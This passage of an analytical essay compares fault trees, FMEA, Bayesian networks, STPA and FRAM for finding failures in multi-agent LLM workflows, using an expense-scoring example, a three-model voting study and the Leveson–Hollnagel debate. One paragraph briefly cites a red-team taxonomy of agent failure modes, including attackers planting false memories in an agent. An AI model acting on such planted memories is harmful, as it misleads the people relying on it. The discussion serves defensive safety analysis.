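Recording only the direction of a deviation causes a larger error. In *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis*, Jahanian, Parker and colleagues trace "false high" and "false low" values backwards through industrial control programs. If the average of two readings is falsely high, they infer that at least one of them is too. By the same reasoning, a falsely low risk score means that at least one agent shifted low. This is correct, but modelling it as an OR gate gives a probability of 19/27 (70.4%),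 because the labels omit the size of each shift, and one low shift is too small to matter.

After two wrong payments have become precedents, one low shift can be enough to cause a failure, so the OR gate is now the right one. It still gives 70.4%, when the true figure is 37.0%, because it also leaves out shifts that cancel each other. Fault trees cannot contain loops, so the analyst would have to notice that payments become precedents and draw a new tree for each stage.

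### Shared causes and the beta factor

These calculations assume that the agents vary independently. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together from a shared cause, such as a manufacturing defect in both a pump and its spare. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of having a spare.

The usual remedy is to add the shared cause to the tree as a basic event. The beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that analysts attribute to the shared cause. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000. With a beta factor of 10%, the shared cause alone disables both once in 1,000, so the second pump adds much less reliability than it would if the failures were independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of software documentation, describes this as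 the most basic model of common causes, since it assumes that the shared cause always disables every component in the group.

The three expense agents use the same language model, which is a shared cause of low shifts. The table assumes that some fraction of each agent's low shifts comes from the model and that the rest are independent. The last column is for a stricter rule, under which a person reviews every claim that scores 48 or more, so a wrong payment needs three low shifts.

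| Share of low shifts with a common cause | Tree for the present rule (two of three) | Tree for the stricter rule (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 3.7% |
| One tenth | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Half | 25.3% | 17.3% |
| All | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A moderate shared cause makes almost no difference under the present rule, because it produces three low shifts on the same claim when two would be enough for a failure, leaving fewer to cause failures on other claims. Even a small shared cause matters a good deal under the stricter rule.

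The two-of-three tree also understates how much relying on one language model adds to the risk. In the tree, the chance of a wrong payment rises from 25.9% to 33.3% when the agents shift together rather than independently. The true chance more than doubles, from 14.8% to 33.3%, because agents that always shift together never cancel one another out.

### Who finds the combination

A fault tree can therefore express a combination of ordinary variations once someone has named it. The dispute is over who finds the combination. In the expense workflow, including it in the tree depended on choosing "low shift" rather than "shift outside tolerance" as the basic event, and the analyst has to make that choice because the rules for drawing gates don't determine it.

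A good analyst working backwards through a fault tree could still find this failure. The software pays the restaurant claim only if the score falls by more than 6 points. An analyst who asks how that could happen will see that one agent could take off 7 points, or several could do so between them. To see this, the analyst has to think about points rather than about which agent failed. An analyst using FRAM would reach the scoring agent by following the couplings, but would also have to realise that small shifts add up there.

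A method called HiP-HOPS automates part of the search for causes. Engineers describe how each component's output could deviate and which internal faults or incoming deviations would cause each deviation. A program then follows the connections from the system's outputs back to its inputs and assembles the fault trees. This resembles tracing variability along couplings in FRAM, except that the engineers normally start from deviations they regard as failures.

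Jahanian and colleagues ran such a search on a power plant's safety program, which had more than 2,170 blocks of logic. One of its functions shuts off a boiler's gas if at least two of three sensors show that the water is dangerously low. Their tool found that a falsely high reading from one pressure sensor could prevent the shutdown, because the program used that reading to correct all three water levels. By their figures, this was over 2,000 times more likely than any particular pair of level sensors reading falsely high. The tool found this hidden dependence by tracing the program, so no engineer had to suspect it first. The failure still required the pressure sensor to malfunction, so it was not a case of ordinary variability.

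The same approach suits some agent workflows. According to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), when a developer wires agents, tools and human checkpoints into a fixed sequence, software can extract a graph of the workflow from the source code. If a main agent instead organises the work through free-form prompts, it may loop or skip a required step, and there is no fixed graph to extract. The code would also not show that a reviewer reads only the summaries.

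### A vote among three models

In November 2026, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues applied this kind of failure logic to a real agent workflow in *More Agents, More Reliable?* The workflow looks up a chemical and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. One agent finds the agency's web page, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and extracts the hazard codes. The researchers asked whether using three different models to read the images, then taking a majority vote, would be more reliable than using one.

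They tested nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, on saved copies of the pages. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can run on their own computers, each read every page ten times. Three of the 270 calls produced no answer because of server errors. An answer counted as correct only if its codes matched the official record exactly. The voter kept each code that appeared in a majority of the available answers.

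No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with several statements, the models differed widely:

| Who reads the page | Failures on pages with several statements | Estimated chance of failure per substance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models' separate results | – | 3.6–6.2% |
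| Vote, estimated from its actual results | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The estimates assume that four out of five substances have several statements. Tunctürk and colleagues call each range an envelope. It shows how much the estimate changes under different starting assumptions about the models' reliability, so GPT-5-mini's range does not shrink to zero even though the model never failed. The envelope does not include the uncertainty from testing only a few substances.

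They calculated the vote's chance of failure with a formula that allows the voter itself to fail:

chance that the system fails = v + (1 − v) × m

Here v is the chance that the voter fails, and m is the chance that at least two models fail on the same substance. Extra agents can reduce m, but they cannot bring the total below v. Tunctürk and colleagues set v at 0.1% for the table. Most of the remaining risk came from the two weaker models failing together and outvoting GPT-5-mini. The vote was therefore much safer than Qwen alone but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. Over ten substances, the calculated chance of making no mistake was 53–70% for the vote and 69–99.5% for GPT-5-mini alone.

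The result depends heavily on how often the voter fails. If it fails on 5% of substances, the system's chance of failure rises to 8.3–10.8%, and the vote loses most of its advantage over Gemini alone. If it fails on 10%, the vote is worse than Gemini alone. Shared causes matter much less in this calculation. Even at their maximum, they raise the upper end of the vote's range from 6.2% to 7.2%.

That reassuring figure depends partly on the formula. Tunctürk and colleagues define the shared part as a fraction of the strongest model's tiny chance of failure, and assume that it makes all three models fail at once. The formula leaves out any weakness that only Gemini and Qwen share, although two models are enough to outvote the third. In these tests the two never failed on the same run, whereas independent failures would have produced about three such runs. But the failures were concentrated on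 a few pages. All seven of Gemini's came from one substance and Qwen's came from three, so there was a 4-in-7 chance of no overlap even if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated.

The study's main weakness is its small number of substances. Reading the same page ten times gives much less information than reading ten different pages. When Tunctürk and colleagues repeated the calculation with each substance counted only once, the envelopes widened to 4.8–40.7% for the vote and 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini, which doesn't show which is more reliable. The models may also have reproduced some of the official classifications from their training data instead of extracting them from the page.

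### The one failure that got through

The models gave 37 wrong answers in total, and the vote corrected 36. In the exception, a run on acetone, the call to Gemini failed with a server error and Qwen omitted one of the codes. With only two answers, the voter keeps a code only if both contain it, so it dropped that code even though GPT-5-mini had read the page correctly.

At first, this seems to support resilience engineering. Qwen omitted a code in 30 of its 70 readings of these pages. The workflow still gave the right result in 29 of those cases, but on this run the vote did not damp the omission. Such omissions were part of the workflow's normal operation. Because the vote usually damped them, nobody looking only at the final results would have noticed how much the workflow depended on having three answers.

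On balance, however, the event supports the failure-based explanation. A server error is a breakdown. Qwen's list was also wrong when Qwen produced it, and a chemist who compared it with the official page would have rejected it. The omission was ordinary only in that it happened often and the voter did not object. A fault tree can represent the event with one AND gate joining a lost call and an omitted code. Given the observed frequencies, this combination should occur in about 0.6% of runs on these pages, so one case in 70 is unsurprising.

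Tunctürk and colleagues had nevertheless left it out of their model, which assumed that three answers always reached the voter. They found the gap by running the workflow. An analyst using FRAM might have found it earlier by asking what the vote needs to work, but so might a fault-tree analyst who asked what happens when an answer is missing.

### Confidence scores in place of failure counts

Tunctürk and colleagues could count failures because they had official records to compare the answers with. Many companies lack such records, and some researchers estimate reliability from the models' own signals instead. Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, did this for an insurance workflow in which four agents prepare data, build a model of claims, review the work and explain it. They derived a confidence score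 for each stage from the probabilities the language model gave to its own words, then combined the scores in a Bayesian network with an AND gate. In one example, most stages scored about 80%, but the whole workflow scored 55%.

They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The calculated chance of success was 87.1% with a low temperature for every agent, 59.2% at the default setting and 42.8% when they raised one agent's temperature well above the default. Nothing had broken in any of these scenarios, so this comes close to using failure logic to model ordinary variability.

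But these percentages were calculated by the network, not counted from successful runs, and there is reason to doubt that they track correctness. When Custers and Aslansefat altered the data in 20 ways, for instance by deleting values or adding noise, the average confidence hardly changed. With Qwen2.5 as the language model, it fell from 60% to 58%. With Llama 2, it stayed at 73%, the highest of the three models tested, although the agents using Llama 2 detected only 45% of the alterations, against 90% for Qwen2.5. The network also has no loops, so if the reviewing agent sends work back, only the final version counts and the revision history is lost. Custers and Aslansefat describe the network as a monitor, not as proof that an output is correct.

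Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, tested whether combining the uncertainty of several stages predicts failure better than monitoring one stage. In their workflow, a planner, an evaluator and a generator answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The network predicts failure if any stage is too uncertain. They measured how well its scores separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

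On 200 questions from the HotpotQA test, the network scored 0.716 with one language model and 0.724 with another, slightly above the generator's own signal at 0.699 and 0.715. On 200 questions from the StrategyQA test, it scored 0.559 and 0.608, below the generator's 0.588 and 0.621. The planner and evaluator signals were no better than chance on StrategyQA, but the network gave them as much weight as the generator's. It also predicted far too many failures on that test because, much as in the expense tree's overcount, one doubtful stage is enough for a predicted failure even if a later stage would have made up for it.

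### Lists of failures and scored paths

Failure mode and effects analysis works in the opposite direction from a fault tree: the analyst lists the ways each part could fail, then works out the consequences. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, used this method for agents in April 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 failure modes, from invented facts and misread instructions to an attacker planting false memories in an agent. It describes the likely effects of each and where in a system it tends to occur.

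Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recommends the list to engineers at the design stage and to testers looking for problems before launch. It is useful for that, but none of the 27 entries is a combination of individually acceptable outputs. The method makes such combinations easy to miss because analysts usually consider one failure at a time. In the expense workflow, they would enter "extraction agent lowers the score by 4 points", see that the claim still scores 52, and record no effect, then do the same for the other two agents.

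Such a list can grow with experience. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after another year of attacks on agent systems. But red teams look for what an attacker could exploit, so they are less likely to find harm that nobody intended.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, give a risk score to each path that a failure could take. Each path is a series of steps through layers such as sensors, data, computation and timing, with a type of failure, such as corruption or delay, at each step. They calculate the score by multiplying the threat's frequency, reach, exploitability, severity and potential to spread, then dividing the result by the effectiveness of the controls.

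Karim and colleagues measure that effectiveness by simulating how the system moves between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic. In their example of a warehouse robot, the controls reduce the chance that a catastrophe occurs within three quarters of a second from about 77% to 51%, which gives an effectiveness of 1.5. The robot's final score is 2,563,283, which has no unit and is useful only for comparison with other paths. The method assumes an adversary trying to cause harm, so it does not address ordinary variability, although the model could in principle include delays that no adversary caused.

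### The case for failure-based methods

The best argument for these methods is that they help people decide what to do first. With the fault tree, the expense company can compare remedies before paying for any of them. The stricter payment rule would cut the estimated chance of a wrong payment from 25.9% to 3.7% if the agents vary independently, but only to 17.3% if half of their low shifts have a common cause. The company should therefore measure how often the agents shift together before relying on the rule. Tunctürk and colleagues' calculation would similarly show a team that already has GPT-5-mini that adding two weaker models and a vote may gain it nothing, and that it should test the voter as carefully as the models.

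Numbers can also be harder to ignore than descriptions, though an organisation may respond to a bad result by stopping the calculations. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from making more. NASA relied on failure mode and effects analysis and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986, after which it came to value fault trees and risk calculations.

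Outsiders can also check a fault tree's claims. Tunctürk and colleagues published their code, the saved pages and the raw results, and they suggest that teams repeat the calculation whenever a model or prompt changes and make release depend on the result. An auditor who doubts the 0.1% chance of voter failure can ask for the voter's error log. A disagreement about whether a scoring function "amplifies" variation is harder to settle when the analysis contains only words. An auditor could even have caught the missing fallback by noticing that the fault tree always had three answers entering the vote, while the code allowed for two.

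## Studies that compare the methods, and the case against functional resonance

To learn which method makes people more likely to notice a dangerous combination of small shifts, researchers must ask analysts to use each method and then compare the findings. A worked example such as the expense workflow cannot show this. A few researchers have tried such comparisons in other industries, usually with one analyst or one small group for each method.

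### A shipping pilot study and a propane feed

Formal Safety Assessment is a procedure for making maritime safety rules. Its guidelines favour quantitative methods and do not explain how to gather expert opinion. In *FRAM in FSA*, Praetorius, Graziano and colleagues ran a pilot study with two focus groups, six people in all, to see whether FRAM could help. They compared the hazards and safety measures found with fault tree analysis and with FRAM in one scenario, and drew the modest conclusion that FRAM could enrich the search for hazards as a complement to other methods. But almost any second look at a scenario would add something to the list. The study would have needed another comparison, in which both groups made fault trees, to show that FRAM adds more than a second look does.

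*A New Systems Approach to Safety Management* (Smith, 2019), a doctoral thesis on Arctic shipping, compares a fault tree, a Bayesian network and FRAM on a system that controls a flow of propane. The system normally works automatically, but a worker can take over with a manual valve. In the fault tree, which came from earlier research, the automatic side has a 73.3% probability of failing and the manual side 37.1%. The system loses control only if both fail, so the probability of losing control is 27.2%.

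The FRAM model led Smith to ask how the worker would know that the automatic side had failed. The design did not specify which sensor set off the alarm. If the alarm used the same pressure sensor as the automatic side, one broken sensor could stop the automatic control and leave the worker unaware of it. Smith gave the alarm its own sensor and reran the fault tree with the new design, and the probability of losing control fell to 14.2%. In the Bayesian network it fell only from 11.5% to 10.4%, but Smith had no data to update that network for the new design.

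This was a useful discovery, but it reveals little about ordinary variability because it starts with a broken sensor. A sensor shared by two safeguards is a standard example of a common cause, which fault-tree analysts also look for. Smith acknowledges that the FRAM analysis was incomplete and considered only the sensor failure. The propane system was hypothetical, so there were no workers to ask about other variations.

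The improvement also depends on how Smith drew the new tree, in which the worker makes a mistake only if both the alarm and the new sensor fail. Multiplying the published figures on that assumption gives 12.9%, slightly less than Smith's 14.2%. If either failure were enough to mislead the worker, the same figures would give 34.4%, and the safer design would look worse than the original. Smith mentions this possibility but does not calculate the result.

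### STPA and accidents in which nothing breaks

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the idea that safety is a problem of control, rather than from failures or variability. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. Accidents happen when this control does not keep the process within safe limits, whether or not a component has failed.

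*Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM* (Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues, 2025) divides STPA into four steps. The analyst describes the system and its goals, identifies the control loops, works out which control actions could be unsafe, and describes the hazards that could follow. In practice, analysts usually first agree on the losses they want to prevent. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or continues it too long or stops it too soon.

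In the expense workflow, the scoring agent is a controller because its score decides whether the software pays a claim. An unsafe control action would be a score below 50 for a claim that a person should review. The analyst then asks why the agent might give that score while working as designed. The claim record and policy notes might each be a little lenient, or earlier wrong payments might have become precedents.

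The analyst would also ask what feedback the finance team receives and find that the team sees only claims that score 50 or more, so it never learns of a wrong payment below that score. A fault-tree analyst could easily miss this gap, because a missing report is not an event. The team could address it by checking a random sample of the claims that the software has paid. STPA would not show how often wrong payments occur, though, and the analyst would still have to notice that three shifts of 4 points add up to 12.

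Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The software held back reverse thrust because its sensors did not yet indicate that the aircraft had landed. Leveson says the crew and the software both did what their instructions required, and that most of the accidents she now sees come from design errors of this type. She gives no count, but she is FRAM's most detailed critic and still agrees that accidents often happen without a failed component.

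However, such accidents can happen without ordinary variability. The Warsaw software would have done the same thing on every landing in those conditions, so an analyst who looked only for variation might have missed it.

A later paper, Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026), includes a hospital case closer to what resilience engineers describe. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted. But this type of operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, and nobody had told her. The physician and nurse did not discuss the drug at their usual handover because they had never needed to, and the electronic record did not state who was responsible for it. Everyone assumed that someone else was giving it.

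The same thing happened three times before investigators looked beyond the nurse's omission to the whole system. Their analysis pointed to changes in the handover, the record system, the assignment of responsibility and the way the hospital introduced new procedures. An analyst using FRAM would probably have said that several sensible habits had combined badly, while Leveson says that nobody controlled the change, but both explanations lead to much the same repairs.

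### STPA against FRAM

To keep the analyses separate, one of Demmer and colleagues applied FRAM and another applied STPA to the same system, and they discussed their results only afterwards. The system was a published mathematical model of people who share a natural resource, such as water, and the organisations that maintain the canals or roads needed to reach it. Demmer and colleagues were particularly interested in how each method treats delays.

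The STPA analyst found that users might leave if their earnings were too low. If the organisations spent too little on maintenance, the infrastructure could deteriorate, which would reduce earnings and discourage further spending until the system collapsed. The FRAM analyst asked what would happen if each function increased or decreased. For instance, stronger political will would speed up use of the resource, and weaker will might stop the project. The analysts reached similar conclusions about the main problems, and Demmer and colleagues decided that neither method was preferable. They recommend using STPA first to prevent foreseeable hazards, then FRAM to work out how to cope with those that remain.

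This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. The FRAM analyst described the functions and how each could vary but did not look for resonance, so the comparison left out the step that distinguishes FRAM. The system also existed only as equations in an article, so there was no work-as-done to study, and nobody could check whether the predicted problems occurred.

Demmer and colleagues also summarise earlier comparisons. In one, on coal-mine incidents, the researchers judged STPA more comprehensive but found its results harder to understand from a diagram. In another, on a submarine accident, the researchers concluded that the methods complement each other but differ greatly in detail and scope. In a third, on a refinery accident, FRAM gave a broader view of later effects, while STPA showed who controls whom. Because these researchers already knew that an accident had happened, their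 results are weak evidence of which method would have warned of it.

McCormack and Read, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, scored four risk assessment methods against a benchmark analysis. Four analysts assessed the same hypothetical manual task, each with a different method (STPA, FRAM, EAST-BL or Net-HARMS). A risk that appeared in both the analyst's list and the benchmark was a hit, and one that appeared only in the analyst's list was a false alarm.

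Hits alone would reward an analyst who listed everything, so the researchers also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for perfect agreement with the benchmark and about 0 for guesswork:

(hits × correct omissions − false alarms × misses) ÷ √(listed × not listed × real × not real)

"Listed" is the number of risks on the analyst's list, and "real" is the number in the benchmark. Suppose there are 100 possible risks, 20 of which are in the benchmark. An analyst who lists 50 risks and gets 18 hits has a coefficient of 0.40. Another who lists 15 and gets 12 hits has a coefficient of 0.63, because the second list contains 3 false alarms instead of 32.

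STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false-alarm rate and the highest coefficient of the four methods. This is the clearest result against FRAM in these comparisons, but each method had only one analyst, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was the best. The benchmark was itself an analysis rather than a record of injuries, so a method could score worse for finding a real risk that the benchmark's makers had missed.

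### What experts find when they look for resonance

Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, interviewed 11 safety experts and held two focus groups with another 18. One group had five human-factors practitioners with little or no experience of FRAM, and the other had 13 railway safety specialists and incident investigators who already knew it.

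Both groups considered how railway staff close a line so that maintenance workers can go onto the track. A signaller controls the trains, a person on site arranges the protection, and a handsignaller instructs approaching drivers. The participants read Hollnagel's explanations of emergence and resonance, then looked for ways variations could combine to cause harm. Farooqi and colleagues judged that 11 of the 13 people who knew FRAM understood the principles, as did three of the five who were unfamiliar with it. Ten of the 13 and two of the five identified complex combinations, and together they found six different ones.

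Some of the problems the participants found were mistakes spreading through the system, rather than resonance in the sense of acceptable variations adding up. In one example, the signaller closes the line in the wrong place. This could happen because someone requests the closure with incorrect details, or because the signaller confirms incorrect details, puts a reminder in the wrong place or does not check the distance between trains. Most colleagues would call each of these an error if they noticed it at the time. One participant spoke of seeing "an error here, propagating to here". The exercise shows that experts can use FRAM's ideas to follow mistakes through a system, but gives much less support to the claim that they can find harmful combinations in which nobody makes a mistake.

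Across the whole study, 13 experts valued FRAM's attention to variability and the connections between functions. Eight, including five who had experience with FRAM, found it slow and complex, and nine complained of unclear definitions or a lack of practical examples. Practitioners said managers expect a safety case to be supported by numbers. This expectation favours fault trees, although two interviewees said analysts can manipulate calculations of human error to get any number they want.

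### Separating the method from the analyst

According to the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance on autonomous systems in healthcare, any comparison of methods will be confounded. If different people use each method, the results reflect their skill as well as the method. If one person uses them all, they learn about the system along the way, which benefits the last method. Experts who take part may also notice something by chance rather than because of the method.

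The guidance instead compares what each method directs attention to. Someone using FRAM might ask why written prescriptions are rarely complete, although official rules require them to be, and what good reasons doctors and nurses have for working that way. Someone using SHERPA, a method for predicting human error, is more likely to identify the risk of a label being put on the wrong syringe. An analyst listing hazards and the barriers against them might think of an automatic pump that operates as if it were authorised to exceed clinical guidelines when it is not. If the methods differ in this way, a single count of hazards is a poor measure of them, because it treats these three different findings as interchangeable.

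Two people might also build different FRAM models of the same system. Demmer and colleagues call the method subjective and expect such differences because there is no standard way to collect the data. Farooqi and colleagues note that there is no rule for how much detail to include. In the studies by Smith, by Demmer and colleagues, and by McCormack and Read, no two people applied FRAM separately to the same system, so these studies cannot show how large the differences would be.

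Hollnagel advises people not to use FRAM unless they know its theory and have practical experience, which they could gain on an authorised course. Trained analysts may well agree with each other more often. But this advice makes poor results hard to interpret, because a supporter can always attribute them to lack of training.

Similar doubts apply to other systems methods. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose*, note that little research has formally tested the reliability and validity of systems-based accident methods, including the one based on Leveson's theory. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a test of Net-HARMS, compared participants' results with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but their combined results were much closer to the expert's. A company might therefore gain more from combining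 three people's separate analyses of its workflow than from choosing carefully between FRAM and STPA for a single analyst.

### Does anyone practise Safety-I?

Leveson first objects that Hollnagel misdescribes how industries approach safety. He uses the term Safety-I for an approach that reacts to accidents and treats people mainly as a hazard. Leveson writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not come across an industry that works this way. She says engineers have always tried to prevent accidents in advance, and designers keep people in systems because people can adapt.

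She is largely right about prevention. By Hollnagel's own account, engineers invented fault trees for a missile accident that had not happened. Lawton (2018) argues in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* that patient safety measures taken in the name of Safety-I often fall short of its original systems thinking, but that this is no reason to dismiss the approach.

Hollnagel's description of how engineers explain accidents is better supported. In her 2026 comparison of the approaches, Leveson writes that standard safety engineering attributes hazards to "linear chains of failure events". She and Hollnagel both consider this inadequate for complex systems, but they disagree about what should replace it.

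Hollnagel has also answered part of Leveson's complaint by insisting that Safety-II should complement Safety-I. This did not satisfy her, and she finds it puzzling that he spends most of a book attacking existing practice and then recommends continuing with it.

### Does resonance add anything to systems theory?

Leveson considers FRAM a way to describe a system, not to analyse it. She compares it to SADT, a technique from the 1960s in which analysts draw functions as boxes and connect their inputs, outputs, controls and resources. She says FRAM mainly changes the boxes to hexagons and adds time and preconditions, which later versions of SADT also included. She doubts that anyone could learn much from such a diagram of a complex system. An aircraft collision-avoidance system that her group specified had at least 10⁴⁰ possible states, far too many for anyone to examine.

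The resemblance is real, so any novelty in FRAM lies in the questions analysts ask about variability, not in its hexagon diagrams. Leveson based her account of FRAM on only two of Hollnagel's books, and she says she has "no experience with FRAM" and cannot evaluate it. Patriarca and colleagues had already published their Monte Carlo version by the time she wrote.

The number of possible states is also less of an obstacle when the variations are common. The expense company can estimate how often it pays the dinner claim without examining every state. If the true rate is 14.8%, 400 runs of that claim would usually give an estimate within about 3.5 percentage points of it. Sampling works badly for very rare accidents, and Leveson's objection holds for those.

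Leveson also reported that she could find no published example of FRAM applied to a complex real system. Smith's thesis, from the year before, includes one. Smith interviewed three ship's captains, built a FRAM model of navigation, and used it to trace the work on board the *Exxon Valdez* on the night the tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989. However, the example explains an accident whose outcome Smith already knew.

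Leveson thinks the principle that successes and failures happen in the same way is wrong. She argues that brakes stop a car because they work as designed and fail to stop it because something is different, so the explanations must differ too. FRAM's supporters can reply that the principle concerns the kind of mechanism, not the details of each event. Patriarca and colleagues trace it to a 1983 remark by Hollnagel that any theory of how people act must explain correct performance as well as error. In the expense workflow, the agents read every claim in the same way, but only some combinations of their shifts end in a wrong payment. An investigator still has to explain what was different about a wrongly paid claim, as Leveson says. Knowing how the agents usually behave helps, because otherwise the investigator might blame one agent for a 4-point shift that it makes on a third of all such claims.

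Leveson's criticism of resonance itself is partly about language. Hollnagel calls the outcomes emergent and non-causal, yet he names variability as their cause. He also uses "nonlinear" to mean disproportionate, while accident researchers use it to mean that events do not follow one another in a chain. Leveson thinks that without these confusions, resonance is mostly feedback control, a basic idea in engineering.

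Leveson's objection is sound about causes, but it doesn't refute the mechanism. Three low shifts can add up to a wrong payment without any feedback, and only the loop through earlier decisions fits her description. She could still reply that systems theory already covers both cases, since it holds that safety depends on how components interact. FRAM then needs a practical justification, which is that asking how each function normally varies helps people notice interactions they would otherwise miss.

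### Who sets the safe boundary

Leveson's 2026 paper states the alternative more clearly. In standard safety engineering, variability matters only when behaviour moves outside safe boundaries. Her own approach is to design the whole system so that variability does no harm. A supporter of FRAM would object that every expense agent stays within its boundary and the company still pays the wrong claim. A good answer, based on Leveson's approach, is that the company set the agents' boundaries separately when it should have derived them from the limit for the whole workflow.

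If each of the three agents may lower a score by up to *t* points, the company could wrongly pay any claim that deserves a score of at least 50 but less than 50 + 3*t*. With the present tolerance of 5 points, that upper limit is 65. A tolerance of 2 points would protect the dinner claim, because its score of 56 could fall no lower than 50 and a person would still review it. Claims that deserve 51 would remain at risk unless the agents hardly varied. The company would also have to replace or correct agents that now pass its checks, and precedents could use up the new margin.

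So an engineer who starts from the limit for the whole system can deal with ordinary variability without the idea of resonance. But setting *t* requires knowing how much each agent normally varies and whether the agents vary together, which is information analysts are supposed to collect when they use FRAM.

The two schools differ more sharply over what people can learn from success. Leveson argues that people often learn the wrong lesson from it. Staff who skip a step without harm conclude that the step is unnecessary, and they discover where the safe boundary was only after crossing it. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw and gradual changes in how operators worked combined to cause a massive overdose. Smith, by contrast, argues that many near misses never appear in accident reports because the outcome looks normal, and that an analyst can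 find them only by studying successful work.

The precedents in the expense workflow illustrate both arguments. Wrong payments look like successes, so a company that treated every payment that went through without trouble as good work would be using some of its mistakes as examples to follow. Studying successes is useful when someone can independently check that the work was right. If a person rechecked some of those payments against the policy, the company could find the mistakes long before an auditor did.

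### Evidence that Safety-II makes anyone safer

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) groups Safety-II with related movements under the name "New-View" and describes their main tenets as untested propositions. According to Cooper, no peer-reviewed study had shown that they improve safety or reduce injuries, although regulators in several countries had begun to adopt them. Cooper also argues that advocates keep changing their definitions and that they use Safety-I methods when they face an actual safety problem.

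Cooper quotes a 2012 reply in which Hollnagel and a co-author called Safety-II "not a new discipline or a new practice" but a new perspective. This explains why Safety-II has few tools of its own, but it also makes the idea harder to test, because nobody can run a trial until someone specifies what people who hold that perspective will do differently.

FRAM is more specific, so Cooper's criticism applies to it more narrowly. Clay-Williams and colleagues' clinicians used a FRAM model to discover that a draft guideline relied on an unrealistic meeting. This is evidence that the method can reveal faults in a plan, but not that patients came to less harm. None of the comparisons from shipping, propane control or railways measured accidents before and after, either.

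Leveson's approach has a longer record, but she supports it mainly by pointing to industries such as aviation that use system safety engineering and have few accidents. Aircraft, training and regulation also changed over the same decades, so aviation's safety record cannot show how much any one method contributed. Many of the healthcare applications she calls promising are theses and workshop talks.

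### A metaphor that fits any accident

One practitioner in Farooqi and colleagues' study said that resonance was "a metaphor that doesn't really speak to me". A more serious complaint is that resonance can be made to fit any accident, because an investigator can always find several people or programs that did something slightly unusual and say that their variations resonated. Leveson similarly writes that she could surely find an accident that the idea explains.

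FRAM's supporters reply that the method is not meant to produce explanations or forecasts. According to *Strengths & Weaknesses*, a page on the method's website, FRAM provides analysts with guidance and clues about where to look, "but not with answers". The same page says the method seems difficult because it is new. That explanation is weaker now, because Hollnagel introduced FRAM in 2004 and experienced users still told Farooqi and colleagues that it was slow. The point about clues is fair, but FRAM is a poor guide if its clues lead analysts to problems less often than another method's do.

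Researchers can answer the charge by predicting which variations will cause trouble and then checking what happens. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, tested an existing FRAM model of a driver overtaking another vehicle against the behaviour of people in a driving simulator. They scored the model's predictions by hits and false alarms, as McCormack and Read did, and found that its ability to predict was limited.

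This result counts against that model, but it also shows that a FRAM model can make predictions that turn out to be wrong, so FRAM does more than supply explanations afterwards that fit any outcome. The result covers one model of one driving manoeuvre, so it cannot settle whether FRAM predicts badly in general. Fault trees and STPA would have to be tested in the same way on the same manoeuvre to show whether they do better.

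### Choosing between the methods

Most of the comparative studies end by recommending a combination of methods. Slater (2025), in *The Full Set*, proposes one from a FRAM user's perspective. Fault trees and human-error calculations would supply the expected performance of each part, Leveson's theory would show who oversees what, and a quantitative FRAM model would simulate how small variations spread. Slater doesn't test whether this combination finds more problems than a single method used thoroughly. The proposal is plausible because the methods miss different problems, but a company would have to pay for three analyses and keep them up to date.

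| Method | Unit of analysis | Data needed | Output | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | One part and the ways it can fail | List of parts and knowledge of their effects | List of failures and their consequences | Harm that needs several small deviations at once |
| Fault tree | Events leading to one unwanted outcome | System logic and event probabilities | Sufficient combinations of events and a probability | Variation that the analyst did not define as an event |
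| Bayesian network | States of components or events | Probability of each state given its causes | Probabilities that analysts can update | Feedback loops and dependencies without data |
| STPA | Control actions and feedback | Control structure and the losses to prevent | Unsafe control actions and ways they could arise | How large and how frequent normal variation is |
| FRAM | Functions and their couplings | Accounts or records of everyday work | Possible combinations of variability and what to monitor | How likely each combination is |

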